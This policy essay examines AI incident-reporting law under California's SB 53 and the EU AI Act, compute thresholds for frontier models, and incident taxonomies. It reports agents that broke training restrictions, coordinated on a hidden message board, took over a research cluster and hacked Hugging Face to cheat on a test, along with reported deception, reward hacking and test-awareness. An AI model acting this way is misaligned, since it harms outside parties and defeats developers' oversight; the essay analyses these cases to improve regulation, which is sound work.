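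OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones. One possible reason is that its definition of an incident requires an actual outcome, so a company may have nothing to report if an agent breaks out but is caught before doing serious harm.

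Companies may also be able to avoid reporting incidents that involve unreleased models. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The duty to report serious incidents applies to companies that put models on the market, so according to the commentary, companies could argue that a model still under test creates no duty. Andrš (2026), however, warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that a model kept in-house is out of scope. The July breach involved both the research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. It would be less clear whether the law covered a breach by a research model alone.

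In September, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another security event, the "RubyGems" incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an event must be before it has to be reported.

The AI Office can also request information from companies. According to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), it sent formal requests to the two companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. One request concerned an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. This power makes a poor incident definition less damaging, but it only helps once the regulator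 has heard that something happened. Experts also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

### Conditions that only an investigation can settle

Under both laws, a company has to reach conclusions about an incident before it knows whether it must report it, and it often can't reach those conclusions without an investigation. This fault is worse in California's law. Arnold and Llerena call it a chicken-and-egg problem, since incident reports exist to produce the information that the law requires in advance.

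A security engineer can tell from a log in an afternoon whether an agent in the July breach logged in to another company's server. It is harder to establish whether the agents deceived their developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and still reached a mixed conclusion on deception. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline would have run out on 4 August, three weeks before the investigators published.

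The problem grows when a law requires several uncertain conditions. Suppose a company's lawyers think three conditions are independent and each is 70% likely to hold. The chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The lawyers can honestly advise that no report is due, even though they think each condition is probably met.

California's form has the same fault. Its second field is for the reasons the incident qualifies, so a company that is unsure whether it does has trouble filling it in. The law sensibly lets a company amend its report when it learns more, but the company must first have decided that the event was a critical safety incident.

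Rules like this can also reward companies for not looking for incidents, since a company that doesn't read its agents' transcripts won't find deception in them. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that if a duty to report depends on a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, companies have a reason to assess less carefully or not at all.

### Harm, near misses and unexpected behaviour

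Drafters can avoid some of this by choosing a trigger that depends on facts a company will have early on. The main candidates are harm, near misses and unexpected behaviour. The table applies each to the July case, using the dates in OpenAI's account.

| Trigger | What the company must know | When OpenAI would have had to report |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm, as in most of SB 53 | People died or were injured, or losses were enormous | Never |
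| Any harm to an outsider | An agent broke into someone else's system | 20 July, on connecting its agents to the breach |
| Near miss | The event could have caused serious harm | Arguably 5 July, on opening a security incident |
| Unexpected behaviour | An agent did something its developer had tried to prevent | Late May, when a team saw the message board and the internet access |

**Harm** is the easiest trigger to apply, and courts and insurers already know how to establish it. But if developers must report only severe harm, a government will mostly receive reports of events it has already seen on the news. Requiring reports of any harm to an outsider would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but only after the damage was done. It would also have excluded the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster, because the victim was the developer.

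**Near misses** give earlier warning. Wei and Heim count them as incidents alongside harm events, though they found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm, so the classification depends on which harm is meant. The Hugging Face breach was a harm event for Hugging Face, but a near miss if the harm is mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. A near-miss rule needs to specify which harm counts. Otherwise companies have to estimate what might have happened, which can be as hard as deciding whether a model was deceptive.

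On 5 July, OpenAI's security team knew that agents had brought down an important internal service and that exposed credentials needed removing. The team treated this as a security fault, repaired it and restarted the tests. With hindsight, this looks like a near miss, but a duty to report near misses would have helped only if somebody had recognised it as one at the time.

**Unexpected behaviour** is the earliest trigger for a report and requires the least interpretation of consequences. Arnold and Llerena want reporting to depend on whether an event would change the public's or the government's understanding of risk. They suggest reporting events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety and security. In the July case, this would have led to a report about six weeks before the breach.

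A report to the state might not have prevented anything. OpenAI's own security leads did not understand the significance of the message board, and a state official reading two sentences about it would probably not have done better. A reporting requirement is more likely to help inside the company. If the law had required a report whenever an agent got around a restriction, the team that saw it in May would have had to tell someone with the authority to stop the training run.

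This trigger is weak because expectations are subjective and change. METR had already found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, so a developer could say that cheating no longer surprised it. A better version would compare behaviour with restrictions the company wrote down beforehand. OpenAI had intended many of the agents in its training runs to have no internet access and no contact with each other. Agents broke both restrictions in May, and recognising this required no theory of machine deception.

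### The case for narrow triggers

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. There is good reason to limit its scope. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). If each unauthorised message were a separate reportable event, one week of testing would overwhelm a small state office and make the few important reports very hard to find.

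This argument is mostly about how to count incidents and when to report them. A rule could treat connected events as a single incident, and companies could report minor ones together at regular intervals. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for many events and rapid notice only for the most severe. California could collect periodic reports through an existing channel, since large developers already send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Wei and Heim also discuss combining mandatory reporting above a threshold with a voluntary channel for events below it. For now, California's problem is too few reports, since its law did not require any for the best-known AI incident of the year.

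Cost is a serious objection to requiring companies to report unexpected behaviour. Filling in four fields takes very little time, but a company must first notice the behaviour, which means monitoring a huge number of agents. After the breach, OpenAI told reporters that better security for training and testing its models had taken "substantial engineering work" (Fortune (2026)). But OpenAI also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. A company testing models that can attack other people's computers probably ought to pay for such monitoring whether or not it has to file reports.

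Narrow triggers also have the advantage of clarity. A company knows whether somebody has died, while a vague duty backed by penalties can lead lawyers to report everything or argue about every word. This is a fair criticism of a rule that says only "unexpected behaviour", but a weaker defence of SB 53, whose deception category is both narrow and unclear. A wide trigger can be clearer than a narrow one if it refers to things engineers can observe, such as an agent connecting to a network its developer had closed to it.

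Companies may also become less candid if admitting incidents gets them into trouble. OpenAI published far more about the July incident than any American law required, and California's attorney general then investigated it. Arnold and Llerena worry that a largely voluntary system exposes open companies to more scrutiny than secretive ones. Wider mandatory reporting would reduce that unfairness because competitors would also have to disclose their incidents. The European Commission has tried to reassure companies by making clear in its reporting template that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

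Arnold and Llerena would make reporting triggers broader when the report takes less work. A short notice can have a broad trigger, and the narrow categories in today's laws could then apply to longer, more demanding disclosures. This seems the best answer to the objections about floods of reports and cost. SB 53 currently sets very narrow conditions for one of the shortest forms.

### Proposals since the breach

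GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, recommends that governments:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents during training, testing and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases
4. make it easier to trace an agent to its operator
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly
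7. require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

The first two would bring the July breach within California's law. The third addresses the limits of a voluntary investigation, in which the company being investigated negotiates the questions. GovAI notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation either, so a wider definition would not have been enough for the public to learn how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

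OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August, eighteen days after Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), the company had not supported the law until Newsom signed it. It now wants the law to cover models during training and testing, and wants developers to monitor them for possible serious incidents. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that has often criticised OpenAI, welcomed the request because policymakers still find it strange that a model can be dangerous before release.

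OpenAI's proposed definition is narrow, however. It covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. This describes the Hugging Face breach almost exactly, but it would probably not cover the message board in May, the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster or the model that posted to GitHub. An amendment confined to training and testing would also miss the medical wholesaler's agent, which ran on a released model. The word "could" is an improvement because it brings in some near misses, but the wording would mainly prepare lawmakers for another incident like the one in July.

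At the federal level, companies still have broad discretion. Mission Local reported in September that members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI after the breach, with little success. OpenAI has since urged Congress to pass "clear incident-reporting rules" that would apply only to a handful of well-funded laboratories. Limiting the duty to a few companies would ease much of the concern about burden without limiting the kinds of event they must report. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described a system in which companies decide how, when and what to report after a breakout.

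A federal rule could also replace California's in practice. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal reporting standard that is substantially equivalent to the state's own, or stricter. If Congress copied the definition that three states now share, its rule could qualify, and a breach like July's might still go unreported under either rule.

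## Compute thresholds that stop marking the frontier

A better incident definition helps only if the law also covers the company and the model involved. Under SB 53 and the EU AI Act, coverage depends largely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had built some of its frontier models with less compute than California's threshold, so the threshold no longer reliably identifies the models lawmakers had in mind.

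### Why lawmakers count operations

Ideally, a law would cover models according to how dangerous they are, but nobody knows how dangerous a model is before it exists, and the danger is hard to measure afterwards. Compute is much easier to measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives three reasons why compute thresholds are popular: established methods exist for measuring compute, a developer can estimate it before building the model, and the data centre operator may be able to check it. A compute threshold also spares small companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies could carry out a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year.

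SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text reproduced by the California Department of Technology, this count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a frontier model.

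The EU's threshold is ten times lower than California's, at 10^25 operations. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the law presumes a model above this threshold poses systemic risk, which triggers additional obligations. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). The EU therefore uses compute as a proxy for capability, while California considers only compute. California would classify a mediocre model trained with 2×10^26 operations as a frontier model, but not a highly capable one trained with 9×10^25.

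California's figure first appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 became the first to reach it in February 2025. New York, Illinois and a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, now use the same figure. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, sees no strong technical basis for any of these definitions.

### What Anthropic's disclosure changes

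Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports in the post *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations, and in many cases far fewer, for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations on any one model. Anthropic's totals include RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, so they seem to count roughly the same computation as SB 53.

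Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough and "most" allows for several. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, thinks Anthropic's largest models may well have exceeded 10^26.

The gap is in how the law covers individual models. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says the safety framework that large developers must publish "applies to the developer's frontier models". The duty to send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use also refers to frontier models, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. A company could therefore meet the definition because of one huge model, then release a more capable one trained with 8×10^25 operations without having to cover it in either document. Anthropic may choose to treat all its strong models alike, but the law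 doesn't clearly require this.

A new company that reached the frontier without ever starting a training run above 10^26 operations would not count as a frontier developer, however capable its models or large its revenue, so the rules for frontier developers would not apply to it. This matters even if no such company exists today, because Kaplan's claim about staying at the frontier describes how one could arise.

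### How fast a capability drops below the line

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. This means that a developer can reach the same ability with a sixth of the compute a year later. Take a capability that needs 3×10^26 operations today, three times California's threshold. After *t* years it needs

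3×10^26 ÷ 6^*t*

operations. That is 5×10^25 after one year, half the threshold. The capability crosses the line when 6^*t* = 3, so *t* = ln 3 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 0.61 years, or a little over seven months. It takes about 23 months to fall below the EU's line.

The calculation assumes that:

- efficiency improves at a steady rate
- the average rate holds for this particular capability, and for RL as well as earlier training
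- the developer in question knows the new methods, which leading companies often keep secret
- gains are the same at every scale of training.

A developer with less compute may gain less from a new technique than the headline rate of algorithmic progress suggests. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods that help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones.

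Estimates of the rate also differ widely. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained combinations of model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for the capability in the example would fall below California's threshold in about 21 months. But they used public methods and at most 10^19 operations per run, a ten-millionth of the threshold. I would not use either rate to predict a precise date, but even the slower one puts the compute needed below the threshold within two years.

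More models also exceed the threshold as training budgets grow. The research group Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this "scope creep". A fixed threshold can cover too many companies while missing some of the most capable models.

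### Five factors for choosing a replacement

The yearly review of SB 53's definitions falls to California's Department of Technology. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists five factors that the department must consider:

1. similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules
2. input from academics, companies, the open-source community and government
3. whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover it
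4. how simple that determination is
5. whether people other than the developer can verify it.

The table applies them to the main candidates.

| Factor | Moving compute figure | Capability tests | Pretraining loss | Company size or spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with other rules | Good | Partial: the EU's underlying test is capability | Poor | Partial: SB 53 already has a revenue line |
| Stakeholders' views | Divided | Support as part of a mix | Divided | Divided |
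| Known in advance | Yes, if the schedule is public | No | Only by forecast | Revenue yes, spending mostly |
| Simple | Fairly | No | One number, but hard to standardise | Yes |
| Verifiable by outsiders | With data-centre records | With access to the model | With access to the unfinished model | With audited accounts |

Three of the five factors favour measures that are available early, simple and easy to check, and none concerns how well a measure tracks danger. The department must also keep the definition of a frontier model aimed at "the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Without that requirement, the factors would favour a company's revenue, which is a poor indicator of what its models can do.

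For the second factor, the department accepted comments only until 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's post, so the submissions could not take the post into account. For the first, the department must follow a federal definition where that suits the law's purposes, but Congress has yet to settle on one. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious frontier AI bills under consideration.

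### A lower or moving number

Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25, according to 机器之心. This would match the EU's figure and probably bring many of the missed models back under the law. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress (ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years). To keep covering the same capability, the threshold would have to fall from 10^26 to about 1.7×10^25 after one year and 2.8×10^24 after two.

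A falling threshold would also cover more companies. Anthropic reportedly wrote a federal draft that also uses a 10^25 threshold, and the technology investor David Sacks objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post). A revenue condition like SB 53's would address much of this objection, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

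How low the threshold should be depends on its purpose. If lawmakers want to monitor the leading companies, it could even rise as budgets grow. If they want to cover every model with a dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, it has to fall, because that ability remains just as dangerous after better models exist. SB 53 mixes these aims. It defines catastrophic risk by deaths and monetary damage but directs its reviewers to identify the frontier.

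A published schedule of threshold reductions would let developers know in advance whether the law will cover them, but an emergency change halfway through a training run would give them no such notice. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends that regulators be able to revise thresholds quickly, as the European Commission can.

Compute is also harder to verify from outside than its reputation suggests. A common rule of thumb for the first stage of training multiplies three numbers: six, the model's active parameters (the weights it uses for any one piece of text) and the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each of them:

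6 × (650 billion) × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3×10^26

After the disclosure, Nesov suggested 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7×10^25 operations. The two guesses fall on opposite sides of California's threshold. An inspector with the data centre's records could tell which was closer, but the models' users could not.

### Capability tests

Testing a model's capabilities comes closest to measuring what lawmakers care about. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal agency develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would apply regardless of how efficient a model is, and it would cover distilled models, which are small models that acquire their abilities from larger ones. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed them.

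Capability tests take a lot of work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes threat simulations, in which one group of novices might attempt a sequence of steps standing in for a biological attack with the model's help, and another group without it. The difference in their success rates measures how much the model contributes. Such tests require recruits, specialists and a finished or nearly finished model, so they are complicated and give little advance notice.

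A cheaper alternative is a capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic uses its own version of Epoch AI's index, with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Scores on Anthropic's version are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, an unofficial summary of the group's work. A law that set a threshold of 150 points would have to specify which version of the index it meant, and the index would need new tests as models approach the maximum score on the old ones.

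Outsiders can repeat a test if they have the model, and Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to embedded evaluators. Kaplan also argues that a company can artificially lower a capability score only by making its product worse or lying about the results. A model that deliberately underperforms would be a separate problem.

### Pretraining loss

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss is attractive because it sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and is available before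 the RL stage begins.

Kaplan's first objection is that loss misses everything a model learns from RL. 机器之心 reports the losses that OpenAI published, alongside scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern. All three had a loss of about 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

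Kaplan also warns that companies could easily make their pretraining loss look worse without weakening the final product, either by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining or by adding a second training objective. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so they wouldn't complain.

The remaining objection is that limiting only pretraining could be unsafe, because companies would put more effort into RL, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In an automated audit of four Claude models that went through RL and other later training together, the ones with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. Misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the weakest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls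 this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that stronger pretraining lets models do more reasoning that no monitor can read.

These objections concern a limit on development, and only some of them apply fully to a reporting threshold. A company that crosses a reporting threshold has to file documents but can carry on training, so it has less reason to shift towards RL. However, the threshold still fails to account for RL and is still easy to manipulate.

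Losses are also comparable only if developers measure them the same way. OpenAI reports a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, measured on OpenAI's own code, and Anthropic reports 0.237 for Fable 5.2. Yet Anthropic's index puts the two models only three points apart, at 176.4 and 179.4, so the losses are clearly on different scales. A regulator would need one set of hidden text, one scoring method and access to each model before RL. Loss seems to me the weakest of the four as a basis for deciding whom a law covers. It is more useful as an early warning, and Kaplan wants to keep it for that purpose, alongside measures of final capability, evasion of monitoring and AI's contribution to AI research.

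### Company size and spending

Legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold for extra duties from $100 million to $500 million to address opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The same round of changes excluded models below the compute threshold. Accountants can check revenue, and a company knows last year's figure before it starts training. But a revenue threshold would miss a well-funded laboratory that has no product yet and therefore no revenue.

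A threshold based on research spending would catch that laboratory. It should also stay useful longer than one based on the cost of a single training run, which falls whenever methods improve or chips get cheaper. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company that halves the cost of training one model is likely to spend the savings on more experiments, so its total research budget may still identify it as a leader.

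Some proposals now base their rules on the company as well as the model. A proposed California ballot measure would regulate companies that conduct substantial AI research in the state and meet certain scale thresholds, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, which would make the choice of threshold less important for those duties. *The California Report* had advised against generic company-level thresholds in 2025, and a threshold based on size alone would indeed burden a large firm that builds only harmless models.

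The report suggested using compute as a quick first filter, and *Beyond Training* likewise calls it a useful pre-screen. Research spending could serve as a second filter, so that a company meeting either test would have to show what its strongest models can do. Anthropic would then need a safety framework for a highly capable model that took 8×10^25 operations, and a developer whose expensive model performed poorly could ask for an exemption, as it already can in Europe.

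## Incident categories that age, and comparison over time

Someone has to categorize each reported incident before it can be counted. Categories go out of date, as thresholds and definitions do, but they are harder to replace because changing them also disrupts comparisons with earlier years. If an agency redefines "misuse" in 2027, a rise in reported cases that year might come from more misuse or from the new definition.

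According to Sidhu and colleagues, one open problem in AI incident governance is how to choose categories that stay meaningful as technology changes, "without continual revision that breaks comparability over time". Most incidents may end up under "other" if an agency never revises its categories, but an agency that revises them every year can't tell whether anything is getting worse. Health statisticians have faced the same choice for over a century and have a fairly good answer, although it works best with far more data than AI regulators have.

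### What to sort by

The main taxonomies in use for AI incidents differ in what they sort by.

| Taxonomy | Sorts by | Example categories |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) | What the system was for, how it worked and why it failed technically | Translation; transformer network; distributional bias |
| CSET AI Harm Taxonomy | Harm | Injury, financial loss, violation of rights |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Who or what caused the event, whether it was intentional, and when it happened | Intentional, after release |
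| MIT domain taxonomy | Type of risk, in seven domains | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |

Method categories go out of date fastest. Adding transformers to a list that predates them would not help for long, because nearly every new incident would then fall into that one category. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), who introduced GMF in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, tried to slow this down by using general terms and letting annotators create new tags as they worked. Open tags can cover new technology immediately, but they can make comparisons between years misleading. A tag created in 2024 will show no incidents for 2022, whether or not any happened, unless someone rereads the 2022 reports.

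Technical causes should outlast any one method, but outsiders often have to guess them. In the first 41 incidents labelled under GMF, annotators recorded an average of 1.2 goals and 3.8 technical causes per incident, and marked just over half of all labels as "potential" rather than "known". Some incidents have no technical cause. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) points out that GMF fits poorly when the system works as designed and somebody misuses it, for example to make political deepfakes.

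MIT's causal taxonomy avoids technical detail, so its questions will probably still make sense in ten years, but the answers are getting less clear. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, though nobody had told them to. Someone classifying that incident would have to decide whose intention counts.

Harm categories probably age slowest, because people will still die, lose money and have their data stolen, whatever architecture replaces the transformer. CSET's taxonomy requires tangible harm to involve observable injury, loss or damage, which someone classifying the incident can often establish from a news story. Intangible harm is harder to establish and depends partly on social norms, which change over time.

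Harm categories last partly because they leave out causes and methods. Under a harm taxonomy, coders would file the Hugging Face breach under stolen data, along with break-ins by human criminals using AI tools, and readers could not tell from the totals that agents had started breaking into systems unprompted. It therefore makes sense to keep long-term statistics in harm categories and record causes and methods in separate fields that the agency revises more often.

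### Several taxonomies in one database

The AI Incident Database, which draws mainly on news reports, hosts all the taxonomies in the table. *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, published by the database, explains that reasonable people can classify the same incident differently for good reasons. Sidhu and colleagues think taxonomies can coexist in a way that legal definitions cannot. Legal definitions determine who must report, so somebody eventually has to resolve conflicts between them, whereas people can use different taxonomies to answer different questions about the same event.

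Hosting several taxonomies also helps with comparison over time, because editors can keep using an old taxonomy alongside its replacement. The current taxonomies have already changed; CSET's, for example, is a second edition, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*.

The drawback is the amount of work. When the database held just over 750 incidents in 2024, people had classified 214 of them under CSET's taxonomy and 188 under GMF. A trend drawn from the GMF labels would have covered about a quarter of the incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* reports that a tool based on a language model has since classified all 1,200 incidents that the database held in October 2025 under MIT's taxonomies.

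### The database's 2022 revision

The database has also revised its basic unit, the incident. By 2022 its editors had handled more than 2,000 reports covering over 300 incidents. They also had a backlog of reports that did not qualify because no harm was known to have occurred. At least nine of these concerned facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, where nobody had yet documented the system misidentifying a Palestinian. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, set out three changes:

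- **Issues** are alleged harms that have "yet to occur or be detected". The checkpoint reports could go here.
- **Variants** are events with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as a known incident. If a chatbot makes the same harmful mistake with thousands of people, editors need to analyse it only once.
- **Longer identifiers** show which database numbered the incident, which incident it is and which variant. Old numbers still work, because a number on its own means the original incident.

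This revision was careful, since it gave the rejected reports their own tier and left existing incidents' numbers unchanged, but it still affects the counts. Editors might have listed an event as a new incident in 2021 but would record the same event as a variant in 2023, so the number of incidents could level off while the number of harmful events kept growing. Any analysis of a trend that spans 2022 needs to account for variants.

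### How death statistics survive a revision

Health statisticians sort causes of death using the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which has had a new edition roughly every ten years since 1900, and they measure how each revision changes their figures. When the United States moved its death statistics from the ninth edition (ICD-9) to the tenth (ICD-10) in 1999, the number of categories grew from about 5,000 to about 8,000.

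To see how this would affect trends, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, took 1,852,671 death records from 1996, 80% of that year's total, and compared their classification under the two editions. For each cause they calculated a comparability ratio:

ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 ÷ deaths assigned to it under ICD-9

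A ratio of 1 means the revision left the total unchanged, though equal numbers of deaths may have moved into and out of the category.

| Cause of death | Ratio | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 | Coders more often choose the illness that led to the pneumonia |
| Septicaemia (blood poisoning) | 1.1949 | Coders choose it over pneumonia when a certificate lists both, and septic shock now counts |
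| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | Any mention of Alzheimer's counts, where ICD-9 required a definite diagnosis |

Without these ratios, the 1999 figures would have been badly misleading. The country recorded 91,871 deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 1998, and the number appeared to fall by 30.7% in 1999. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio of 0.6982 gives about 64,144, and the real fall from that adjusted figure was 0.7%.

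Nearly all of the apparent fall came from a new instruction to coders. AI agencies should expect similar effects. If a criminal tricks a company's agent into paying false invoices, the event is both misuse and a security failure. A new rule about which category takes priority could move hundreds of reports from one to the other, even if the category names stay the same.

The death statistics also give some support to the idea that categories based on harm last longer than categories based on technology. Suicide and homicide had ratios very close to 1. For transport accidents, ICD-9 grouped deaths by type of vehicle, but ICD-10 groups them by the injured person, such as a pedestrian or cyclist.

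### The same method for AI incidents

Suppose an agency revises its taxonomy and classifies a sample of reports under both versions. It counts 40 cases of misuse under the old version and 50 under the new one, a ratio of 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25. The agency received 400 misuse reports in the last year of the old taxonomy and 600 in the first year of the new one. The 600 reports equal 600 ÷ 1.25 = 480 under the old taxonomy, so misuse reports rose by 20%, not the 50% calculated from the unadjusted counts.

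A sample this small gives an imprecise ratio. If 38 reports counted as misuse under both versions, 2 only under the old and 12 only under the new, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of new to old counts would run from about 1.06 to 1.47. The 600 reports could then correspond to between 407 and 566 under the old version, a rise of 2% to 41%. An agency with only a few hundred reports would do better to classify all of them under both versions than to estimate a ratio. The same people should apply both versions, because coders disagree even when the taxonomy stays the same.

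Ratios also go out of date. The figure for Alzheimer's disease came from deaths in 1996, but doctors were increasingly writing "Alzheimer's-type dementia", which only ICD-10 counts as Alzheimer's disease. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the ratio would be at least 1.69 for deaths in 1998 and perhaps 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999. The mix of AI incidents changes faster, so an agency would need to classify a new sample every year for a while.

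An overall ratio may not suit every subgroup either. The CDC, a US health agency, warns against automatically applying the ratios to particular age, race or sex groups. A ratio for all misuse could similarly be wrong for misuse of agents. A completely new category has no ratio, because its old count is zero.

Even a perfectly corrected count of reports depends on how widely people use a system and how readily they report problems. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to separate these effects for conversations about suicide and self-harm between Americans and chatbots. They estimated that the number of conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the total number of conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million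 to 12 million, so the share with these failures fell by over 40%. These are rough figures, extrapolated largely from OpenAI's data to other companies' chatbots.

### When "other" grows

A growing share of incidents classified as "other" is the obvious sign that a taxonomy needs revising. The share is easy to calculate, and the reports in that category are the ones staff most need to read. However, the share can grow when the taxonomy doesn't need revising, or fail to grow when it does.

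The share of incident reports labeled "other" can fall even as the number of reports that fit no category grows. If 20 of 100 reports are "other" one year and 30 of 300 the next, the share halves from 20% to 10%, although the number rises by 50%.

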